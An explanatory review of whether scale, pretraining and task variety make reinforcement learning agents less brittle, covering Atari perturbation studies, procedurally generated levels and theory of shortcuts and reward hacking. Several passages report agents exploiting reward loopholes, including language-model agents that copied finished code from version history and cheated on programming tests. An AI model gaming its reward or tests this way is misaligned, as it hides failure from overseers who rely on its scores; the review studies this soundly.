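# Do scale, pretraining and broad task training make reinforcement learning agents less brittle?

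## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to be brittle?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Researchers have tested it mainly on games, because a game comes with a score and a program can play it millions of times. The best programs passed human scores on the standard set of Atari video games some years ago, but they had two weaknesses. A program that plays a game very well can fail when the game changes slightly, and a program can score points in a way its designers never intended. "Brittleness" covers both weaknesses, though they have different causes and require different tests. Developers have since begun to train such programs on enormous numbers of tasks, with larger networks, or on top of models that have already learned from text and images. Judging whether these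 methods help requires knowing which of the two weaknesses is being tested.

### How an agent learns to play Pong

In Atari's *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The learning program, or agent, controls the right paddle, and a fixed routine in the game controls the left. Many times a second, the agent receives the last few screen images and picks an action, such as moving up or down. It gets a reward of +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when it misses the ball itself, and 0 the rest of the time. An episode is one match to 21 points, so its total reward lies between −21 and 21. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action based on the images it receives. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward per episode.

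Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, set out the usual formalism, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

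J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The designer can specify what they want in this expression only through R, and the expectation covers only games that follow T. J(π) therefore does not penalise a policy that would fail badly under a slightly different T, or one that collects R in a way the designer would reject.

Most of the Atari agents discussed below are model-free, meaning they don't learn an explicit model of how the ball moves or what a paddle does. DQN, the algorithm that started the Atari work, estimates how much future reward each action will bring. PPO, A3C and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly, using an estimate of future reward as a guide. These methods are attractive because the same code runs on any game. Kansky and colleagues argued that this generality is also a handicap, because a method with no built-in assumptions about the structure of its world doesn't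 favor the ball over anything else that happens to predict reward.

### Failing the task, and succeeding at the wrong one

Perturbation fragility is a large drop in performance after a small change to the environment that makes the task little or no harder. Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious gave an early example using *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained A3C agents on the standard game and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. After this change, the agents averaged 0.60 points per episode, or 11.10 if they also received labels for the objects on screen. Vicarious's system, which learned explicit cause-and-effect rules about objects, scored 41.42.

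The result does not prove that deep reinforcement learning fails under slight changes, though people often cite it as proof. The A3C agents had trained on only 200,000 frames, while later Atari studies commonly use 200 million. The averages cover the best two of five training runs, with a spread of about 20 points for the weaker version. Without a score for the same agents on the unmodified game, we also can't tell how much their performance dropped.

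Loophole exploitation, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

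DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are potential-based. Roughly, this means the agent gains reward for moving to a "better" position and loses the same amount for moving back, so a closed loop adds no net reward. The boat's targets gave new reward on every lap, so circling became the best policy.

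The Breakout agent learned behaviour that worked only while the paddle stayed in its usual row. A more skilful player would presumably cope with a raised paddle. The boat agent had already learned to pursue the reward it was given very well, but that reward favoured circling, so more skill would make it circle more efficiently.

### HackAtari: making the game easier and watching the score fall

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), from the Technical University of Darmstadt, is the most thorough test of how easily changes to a game break Atari agents. The games are closed machine code, so researchers cannot easily rewrite the rules. But the console keeps the state of play in a small working memory, where one cell might hold a car's colour and another a paddle's height. *HackAtari* uses maps of these cells to overwrite chosen values while the game runs. In *Freeway*, where a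 chicken crosses a busy road, writing zeros into cells 77 to 86 turns every car black. *Pong* stores the opponent's height twice, in cells 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the opponent's paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

That second edit exposed a shortcut. The opponent is programmed to move its paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can follow either, and ordinary play doesn't show which one it uses. Heat maps of the pixels that influence the agent's choice don't show this either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. The Darmstadt group therefore built a "lazy enemy", whose paddle stays where it hit the ball for as long as the ball is traveling toward the agent. The ball and the agent's own paddle behave as before, and the opponent is, if anything, worse.

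PPO agents that averaged 16.0 on the normal game averaged −12.6 on the altered one. Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on the altered game, and these reached 18.1, so it can be learned. The original agents did badly because they had been following the wrong object.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to 17 games and about 30 variations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Each agent learned one game through reinforcement learning alone, in most cases over 200 million frames, and then played the variations without further training. They tested six pixel-based algorithms, with three trained copies of each agent and 30 episodes per condition, as well as several agents that received objects instead of raw pixels.

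The study is persuasive because most of its variations make the games easier. If an agent does worse on a harder game, the added difficulty may be the reason, since a competent human would do worse too. But difficulty can't explain why an agent that could cross a road in traffic no longer can when all the traffic stops.

To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. Human scores rose markedly in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in *Bank Heist* and fell clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

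| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Boxing*: player's figure coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
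| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The human study is good evidence that the variations are no harder than the original games, which the argument depends on, but weaker evidence of how fast people adapt without preparation. Everyone played the variation last, after half an hour of practice, and people keep learning while they play, which these agents do not. The sample instruction page for *Freeway* even told players that the cars would be stationary. The averages are also rough, because only about eight people played each game. The paper's title refers to changes in score, not levels of skill. PPO's −15 against the lazy opponent is about what human beginners scored in ordinary *Pong*.

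*Kangaroo* is an odd case. The player is supposed to climb to a lost joey but also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize the punching over the rescue. Removing the monkeys takes away the agent's source of points. That looks more like an old loophole being exposed than like fragility. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents trained from the start on the monkey-free version also scored 0, apparently because they never found the distant reward for reaching the joey.

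SCoBots and IMPALA held up best. SCoBots, which choose actions through decision trees over readable facts about objects, lost the least, about 20 percent overall, but they also started from lower scores. In *Breakout*, they scored 21 both before and after the paddle and ball were recoloured, while PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, stayed above the expert human level on average across the variations, though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study.

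Later work suggests that fragility depends a good deal on how an agent learns and what it receives as input. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) recoloured the bricks in *Breakout*. The performance of agents trained with DQN and its relative QR-DQN collapsed, while that of PPO and A2C agents barely changed. QR-DQN had matched PPO and A2C on the normal game, so its ordinary score did not predict the collapse. The algorithm alone does not explain the difference, because the DQN agents in the Darmstadt tests performed just as well after a similar recolouring.

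In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) changed only the coordinates they gave a transformer network, replacing each object's position on the screen with its position relative to the player. The loss on HackAtari variations fell from 30 percent to 4 percent. However, the object positions came directly from the game's memory, so the agent never had to find objects in an image.

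The basic finding still holds for standard agents. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games so that they could edit rules that the earlier memory-based method could not change, such as the position of ladders. PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games again lost performance under most changes.

### Putting numbers on each fault

A raw drop in points means little across games with different scales. Blüml and colleagues therefore compute a performance change that first subtracts what a random player would score:

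PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M and R are the scores of the agent and of a random player on the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores on the variation. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent now scores the same as a random player. In *Pong* a random player scores about −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's fall from 18 to −15 gives a value of −0.85. IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 gives −0.10. The human players gained the same three points that IMPALA lost, but their value is about +0.55 because their original score was so low. Relative measures make improvements by weak players look large, which is a reason to look at the raw scores as well.

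The choice of baseline matters too. Derstroff and colleagues subtract the game's lowest possible score before calculating the share of performance retained, while Beylier and colleagues simply divide the drop in score by the original score. Beylier's method works in *Breakout*, where scores start at zero, but would give a meaningless result for an agent with a negative score in *Pong*.

An average over variations can also hide complete failure on one of them. IMPALA's average was superhuman, but it scored 0 in *Bank Heist* when two police cars replaced two of the banks. The average is useful for predicting how an agent will typically do, but if an opponent is expected to look for weak spots, the relevant measure is the minimum over all permitted changes. That minimum is harder to get, because testers can only report the worst case they have found.

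Loophole exploitation does not show up in any of these figures, since the agent's score is high. Measuring it requires both the observed reward, on which the agent trains, and a hidden reward that records what the designer wanted. For the boat, the observed reward was the points total, and the hidden reward would have been something like finishing the race quickly. A rise in the observed reward while the hidden reward stalls or falls suggests that the agent is exploiting a loophole. Outside purpose-built tests, such as a later gridworld copy of the boat race, often nobody has written down the hidden reward, since designers who could do so easily would have trained the agent on it.

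There is a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but whether training leads to that change depends on the agent.

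### Do the faults fade, or do they move?

Suppose that developers replace the single-game agent with one that has trained on a vast range of tasks, has a far larger network, or starts from a pretrained model. Both faults might fade. If fragility faded, the performance drop caused by changes that no training task contained would shrink as breadth or size grew, in the worst case as well as on average. The changes must be absent from training because an agent that has practised against lazy opponents will beat them, as the *Pong* result already showed. If loopholes faded, the hidden reward would keep rising along with the observed one as agents got better at optimising.

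The other possibility is that broad training replaces some faults with others. A broadly trained agent might cope with new colours and layouts, but still fail just as badly when a rule changes or somebody rephrases an instruction. It might keep all its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Or it might stop exploiting crude loopholes and find subtler ones, so that the observed reward rises further above the hidden one. Either possibility could produce an improvement on a familiar test, so a study that reports only that improvement cannot distinguish between them.

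The comparison also has to change one thing at a time. In HackAtari, IMPALA held up better than PPO, and Blüml and colleagues think the likely causes lie in how IMPALA trains: its correction for out-of-date experience, its distributed data collection and its smoother updates. IMPALA may also have had a more elaborate network, but this is unclear because the paper describes PPO's network in one place as the standard small one and in another as a design in IMPALA's style. The scores alone therefore cannot separate the effects of training from any effect of architecture.

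## Why might more tasks, larger networks and pretraining help, and what can they not fix?

When developers train a larger network on more tasks and start it from a pretrained model, it is again hard to tell which change helped, because each could help for a different reason. If the tasks vary enough, shortcuts stop working. A large network can hold many skills, so learning one need not erase another. Pretraining can supply concepts, such as what a ball is, that the task data do not fully specify. These are all reasons to expect less perturbation fragility, but they give much less reason to expect agents to exploit fewer loopholes, because an exploit can be the best policy under the reward as written.

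### Variety removes shortcuts that sometimes fail

The *Pong* agents followed the opponent's paddle because it was a good guide to the ball in every match they played. Suppose instead that training draws tasks independently, and that a shortcut of this kind fails in a fraction p of them. The chance that N training tasks never expose it is

(1 − p)^N

If p is 1 percent, the chance that no training task exposes the shortcut is about 37 percent with 100 tasks and 0.004 percent with 1,000. A designer who wants a 95 percent chance of including at least one exposing task needs 299 tasks, or about 30,000 if the shortcut fails in only one task in 10,000. If p is zero, adding tasks doesn't help. For example, ordinary *Pong* matches never include a lazy opponent, no matter how many the agent plays.

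Training tasks that expose a shortcut may not be enough to remove it, because the agent must also lose enough reward in those tasks for training to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for agents that learn the wrong goal. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner fails only when the cheese is elsewhere. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this policy's average return can fall short of the best possible by no more than the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere. So if ten training tasks in 1,000 expose a shortcut, an agent that ignores all ten loses at most 0.01 of average return, and training that stops that close to the optimum may leave the shortcut in place. The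 paper's theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

One proposed remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so that rare mazes become common in training. This requires a simulator that can produce mazes that expose the failure, and a reward that is correct in them. The adversary can't help if the cheese is in the corner of every available maze.

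The formula also assumes independent draws, and real collections of data often violate that. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied robot policies that learned by imitation from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recorded episodes. The pool combines separately collected datasets that are each narrow and overlap little. The camera angle can therefore identify which dataset an image belongs to, and so the likely task. In a small test, the researchers fine-tuned a robot policy on recordings that always paired one viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

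Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the instruction, when two equally large datasets have no overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength is 4/(H + 4), where H is the sum, in bits, of both factors' entropies within each of the two datasets. With one viewpoint and one instruction per dataset, H is 0 and the prediction is perfect. With 16 equally common viewpoints and 16 equally common instructions in each, H is 16 and the value falls to 0.2. It never reaches zero, because the viewpoint still identifies the dataset, and each dataset has its own instructions. Removing the shortcut requires the datasets to overlap, with the same instructions recorded from both sets of viewpoints.

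Too much variety can also mean that different environments require contradictory behaviour. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example with a switch set to 0 or 1. The agent also chooses 0 or 1, and earns a reward of 1 whenever its choice differs from the switch. If both settings are equally likely, an agent that cannot see the switch earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. Biedenkapp notes that agents trained on randomised environments tend to learn behaviour that works well on average but is not the best in any particular environment.

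### Size makes room, and pretraining fills gaps

A larger network would not help with the hidden switch, because the agent's input lacks the information it needs. Extra capacity also doesn't determine which of two rules an agent learns when both earn the same training reward. In *Pong*, a large network can represent either following the ball or following the opponent's paddle. Extra capacity can help when an agent relies on a crude rule because its network is too small to represent a better one. The next section covers experiments on whether larger networks do learn less brittle rules.

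Pretraining brings in information from outside the task. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, worked out what that information can change in a simple case, a linear classifier that starts from weights w₀ and learns by gradient descent. If the training data vary in only some directions, the final weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to the data)

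where w* depends only on the training data. In directions where the data never vary, the starting weights survive untouched.

In a simplified *Pong* where the opponent's paddle is always exactly level with the ball, training fixes the sum of the weights on the two heights but leaves the difference between the weights as it was at the start. A classifier that starts with more weight on the ball keeps that difference, which helps when the opponent freezes. Pretraining could provide that start, and so help where adding ordinary matches cannot. But if the paddle and ball are sometimes at different heights, the data determine both weights whatever their initial values, so a biased dataset produces a biased classifier however good the pretraining.

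Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that classify photographs. They measured how much more accurate a pretrained network was on changed images than networks trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on ordinary images. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when a colour tint went with certain labels in training but not in testing. The advantage was substantial when the tint appeared only in testing. They also compared 55 pretrained networks on ImageNet-V2, a test set that closely resembles the original ImageNet photographs. None had an advantage of more than 1.80 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Scale and pretraining together did little for that shift, but a classifier takes no actions and earns no reward, so the result may not carry over to agents.

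In a hair-colour task, fine-tuning a pretrained network on 64 carefully balanced photographs made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of a large but biased dataset. If the same holds for agents, a few well-chosen tasks could help more than many that share a bias.

### Not knowing which environment this is

Even an agent with the right concepts can be uncertain about what a new task requires, because its training does not fully determine it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that this uncertainty changes which policy is best. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters, either by reading a hand-drawn map of the zoo or by peeking through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95 percent of the time in any zoo. With a limited set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. The training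 reward then favours the map over peeking in every training zoo, so standard reinforcement learning will teach the robot to rely on the map. In a new zoo, however, peeking is better if the robot's accuracy on unfamiliar maps is below 95 percent.

Formally, the training data D leave a probability distribution over the decision processes M that the agent might be in. Facing a new task is like having someone draw one M from that distribution without revealing which. A process with a hidden part is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an epistemic POMDP, because what hides M is the agent's limited knowledge and not a gap in what it can observe. They prove that a policy's expected return on the test equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

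J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The best policy in such a process generally needs memory, because the result of each action is evidence about M. They illustrate this with a game in which an agent guesses which item of clothing a picture shows until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose its training leaves a 70 percent chance that the picture shows a coat and a 30 percent chance that it shows a shirt. With a discount of 0.9, a policy that always guesses "coat" has an expected return of 0.3 × (−10) = −3. A policy that guesses "coat" and then "shirt" has an expected return of −0.3. In their experiment, DQN learned the first kind of policy and repeated its wrong guesses.

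More training tasks narrow the range of possible environments, while memory lets an agent gather evidence about the one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four linked policies on overlapping samples of game levels and combines them. On newly generated levels, it clearly beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. Because the combined policy has no memory, this result is stronger evidence for the value of hedging between possible environments than for the value of gathering information.

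The equation also holds only if the real environment comes from the distribution assumed before training, so it guarantees nothing about changes that the distribution rules out. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* that generalising from a few environments is impossible without some structure or prior knowledge. They assume that rewards and physics vary smoothly with a quantity such as friction, and that the agent can observe the rate of change. The error bound on their estimate of future reward then grows with the square of the distance from the training value. This helps when a floor becomes slightly more slippery, but not when an opponent stops following the ball, because that is not a small change in any such quantity.

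### What a robust agent must have learned

Other theoretical work concerns what an agent must have learned if it copes with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which has arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. A shift is an intervention that resets or transforms a variable. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible under that shift. If regret is low for every mixture of such shifts, one can recover an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility from the agent's choices. The model is exact at zero regret, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

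The proof finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in dry weather. An experimenter forces rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 20 percent, the overall chance is q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half when q is 0.375. An optimal agent starts taking the umbrella at that point, so anyone who knows the value of q at which it switches can calculate the 20 percent. Similar experiments on clouds and wind would recover the causal arrows between them.

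The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with shifts in every variable, although the agent may know which shift has occurred. It holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which some variable's effects cancel out. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine the utility. It therefore covers a choice like whether to carry an umbrella, which does not affect the weather, but not games like *Pong*, where moving the paddle changes where the ball goes. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases.

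Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the world. They assume a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. For any goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

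√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For 50-step goals and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when P is one half. When P is 0.01, the error can reach 0.02, which is twice P, so the agent may have learned nothing about an event that happens one time in a hundred. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to learn a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to low average regret, randomized policies and environments that the agent can only partly observe. Here too, the agent must represent the distinctions that its tasks test, but it need not represent any others. This matches the shortcut calculation, in which an agent has no reason to learn anything beyond a cue that never fails in training.

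These theorems let us infer an agent's knowledge from its competence, but they don't show that training on many tasks will produce either. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine it, and a correlation between two variables usually doesn't show which one causes the other. The 2025 theorem also covers only new goals in an unchanged world. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for all of those goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs that knowledge to cope with changes to the world. Also, although the policy contains a model, the agent may not use it to plan.

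### Loopholes are optima of the written reward

Both theorems measure success against whatever goal or utility the agent has. If regret in the boat race is measured in the game's points, an agent with zero regret in every version of the race would circle wherever circling earned the most points.

A definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, makes this precise. Start with a reference policy under which the observed and hidden rewards are correlated, such as the play of ordinary human racers. The observed reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the hidden reward than the reference policy does:

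J_hidden(π*_observed) < J_hidden(π_reference)

The hackability theorem described earlier, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022), covers any change of policy. The newer definition concerns the optimal policy, which agents get closer to with better training.

Whether variety helps depends on how many tasks share the flaw. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 10 points in every task, while an exploit earns 12 where it works and nothing elsewhere. If it works in one task out of 100, a policy that always tries it averages 0.12 points, so training discourages it. But the best policy uses the exploit in that one task and behaves as intended in the other 99, for an average of 10.02. Training can easily fail to find a gain of 0.2 percent, but this policy still scores higher under the written reward. If the exploit works in all 100 tasks, using it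 everywhere earns 12 points per task. Adding more tasks with the same flaw gives the agent more practice at exploiting it.

Software tasks shared a flaw in *Maco-RL* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on a mixture of tasks. Some agents earned reward by copying finished code from the project's version history or from leftover copies of the program. This happened in two training environments and on two separate benchmarks. The developers then deleted the copies and protected the test files, which changed what earned reward. Exploits can also carry over to tasks that look different. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models that had learned to cheat in one testbed also cheated on two sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set.

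Pretraining might still help in practice. An agent that already tends to finish races may never discover the lagoon, and training cannot reinforce behaviour the agent never tries. But circling would still earn more points, so this protection lasts only as long as the agent doesn't find the exploit.

Planning with a learned world model can add another loophole, because a plan may score well in the model and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that if policies may change freely over time, any two models that order policies differently are exploitable, unless one rates all policies the same. A rare event that the agent's model gets wrong could create such a reversal. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping exploitation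 below a chosen size.

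## How many training tasks does it take, and can a larger network stand in for them?

In generated games, agents often need to train on thousands of different levels before they play new ones as well as familiar ones. A larger network can reduce that number considerably, though larger networks did no better when there were only 100 training levels. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary the number of tasks, the amount of data or the size of the network one at a time. Most of these experiments drew the test tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, which is a milder test than changing a game's rules. They also measured only the observed reward, so they are evidence about perturbation fragility, not loopholes.

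### Generated levels in CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is almost endless. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward.

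The researchers trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so practice per level fell from 2.56 million steps in the smallest set to 16,000 in the largest. They compared the small three-layer network common in Atari work with a deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs.

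| Training levels | Small network: training levels → new levels | Deeper network: training levels → new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 → 66.8 | 99.4 → 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 → 70.5 | 99.2 → 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 → 75.6 | 97.8 → 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 → 78.4 | 97.7 → 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 98.0 → 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 → 90.0 | 98.1 → 98.3 |

The deeper network trained on 500 levels did slightly better on new levels than the small network trained on 4,000. When trained on 2,000, it matched the small network trained on an unlimited number. But the two networks differ in design as well as size, so size may not explain the whole advantage. An even deeper and wider version did better still, though further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

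The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents solved 99.2 percent of their 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only with 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored almost the same on those levels (11.7) as on new ones (11.4). But agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both, so a small gap doesn't mean that an agent plays well.

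Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. This study also isolates the effect of network size better. They kept the IMPALA design and changed only the learning rate and the width, which they doubled or quadrupled for roughly 4 or 16 times as many parameters. After training on 500 levels of each game, the wider networks scored significantly higher on new levels.

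Another of their experiments imitated how agents train on Atari. The agents always played the same levels in the same order, and had to finish one to reach the next. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order. Single-game Atari agents also see nearly identical situations repeatedly, which may partly explain why small edits to a game make them fail.

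Adding more levels cannot expose every shortcut, though. The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, so you can't tell from any number of them whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just heading right.

### More data, or more varied data

Adding training levels often adds data too, so Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) varied the two separately in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They studied offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without playing. They first kept the recordings at one million steps per game and increased the number of Procgen levels from 200 to 100,000. Scores on new levels rose substantially, while training scores barely changed. They then kept the number of levels at 200 and increased the recordings from one million to ten million steps. Both scores rose slightly, and the gap between them stayed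 about the same.

The recordings came from PPO agents that had trained on the same 200 to 100,000 levels. Training on more levels may have made these agents better players to learn from, so variety in the recordings may not account for all of the gain.

The training method also mattered. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, did better on new levels than the offline reinforcement learning methods and the transformers, even when half of the recordings came from a much weaker player. But every offline method did worse than PPO agents that had learned by playing. We therefore can't use results from agents trained by imitation to judge how well reinforcement learning would do with the same variety of tasks.

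Evidence from language models is weaker. *Forge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on optimisation problems, then tested it on other tasks, such as mathematics and following instructions. With about the same amount of data, training on ten kinds of problem gave a score of 53.6, and training on three kinds gave 53.0. This difference is too small to be strong evidence, although the paper calls it striking.

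### A threshold between memorising tasks and solving new ones

A much simpler problem shows how the number of tasks can change what a network learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict numbers, with no actions or rewards. Each task has a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 examples in which y = w·x plus some noise, and must predict y for each new x. Its weights are fixed after training, so it has to work out the task from the examples. The training tasks come from a fixed pool of M vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution.

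The transformer could solve this in two ways. It could treat the pool as the only possible tasks and average the vectors in it, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No method has a lower expected error on the training tasks, but this one does badly if the true vector is not in the pool. The alternative is ridge regression, which is the best method for any vector drawn from the Gaussian:

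ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X and y hold the examples seen so far, and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if no other tasks existed. With tens of thousands, it came close to ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible, even though averaging over the training tasks would have given a lower training error. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of each training task moved the model towards this averaging below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other settings, including a balls-and-urns problem.

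However, the new tasks in this experiment were all linear and came from the same Gaussian as the pool. Crossing the threshold therefore shows that the model can handle new tasks that lie among those it trained on, but not that it can handle tasks from a region that training left out or from a different family, such as curved relationships.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested the first of these limits. Its training vectors came from a cap on the surface of a sphere, and its test vectors came from the opposite side. Transformers succeeded on the test vectors only when the cap extended at least about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. On an ordinary globe, such a cap covers three quarters of the surface. Coverage of the task space therefore matters separately from the number of training tasks.

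When tasks share structure, training can cover fewer of them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses tasks built from low-dimensional subspaces and shows that, in this setting, variety among the training tasks can let a model solve tasks that had zero probability in training.

### Which generated tasks to practise

A task generator can produce many tasks that teach an agent nothing. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles, in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. Most random puzzles are either trivial or impossible, so the researchers estimated the agent's success rate p on thousands of them at a time and trained it on those with the highest p(1 − p). This value is zero if the agent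 always or never succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time.

The agents learned from scratch with PPO for five billion steps, then attempted 74 human-designed puzzles. They solved most of the small ones and a number of the medium ones, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Agents that practised on randomly chosen puzzles did worse at every size, and on the large puzzles they did worse than a policy that acts at random. Both groups used the same generator and trained for the same number of steps, so the choice of training puzzles made the difference. The test puzzles were new to the agents, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them.

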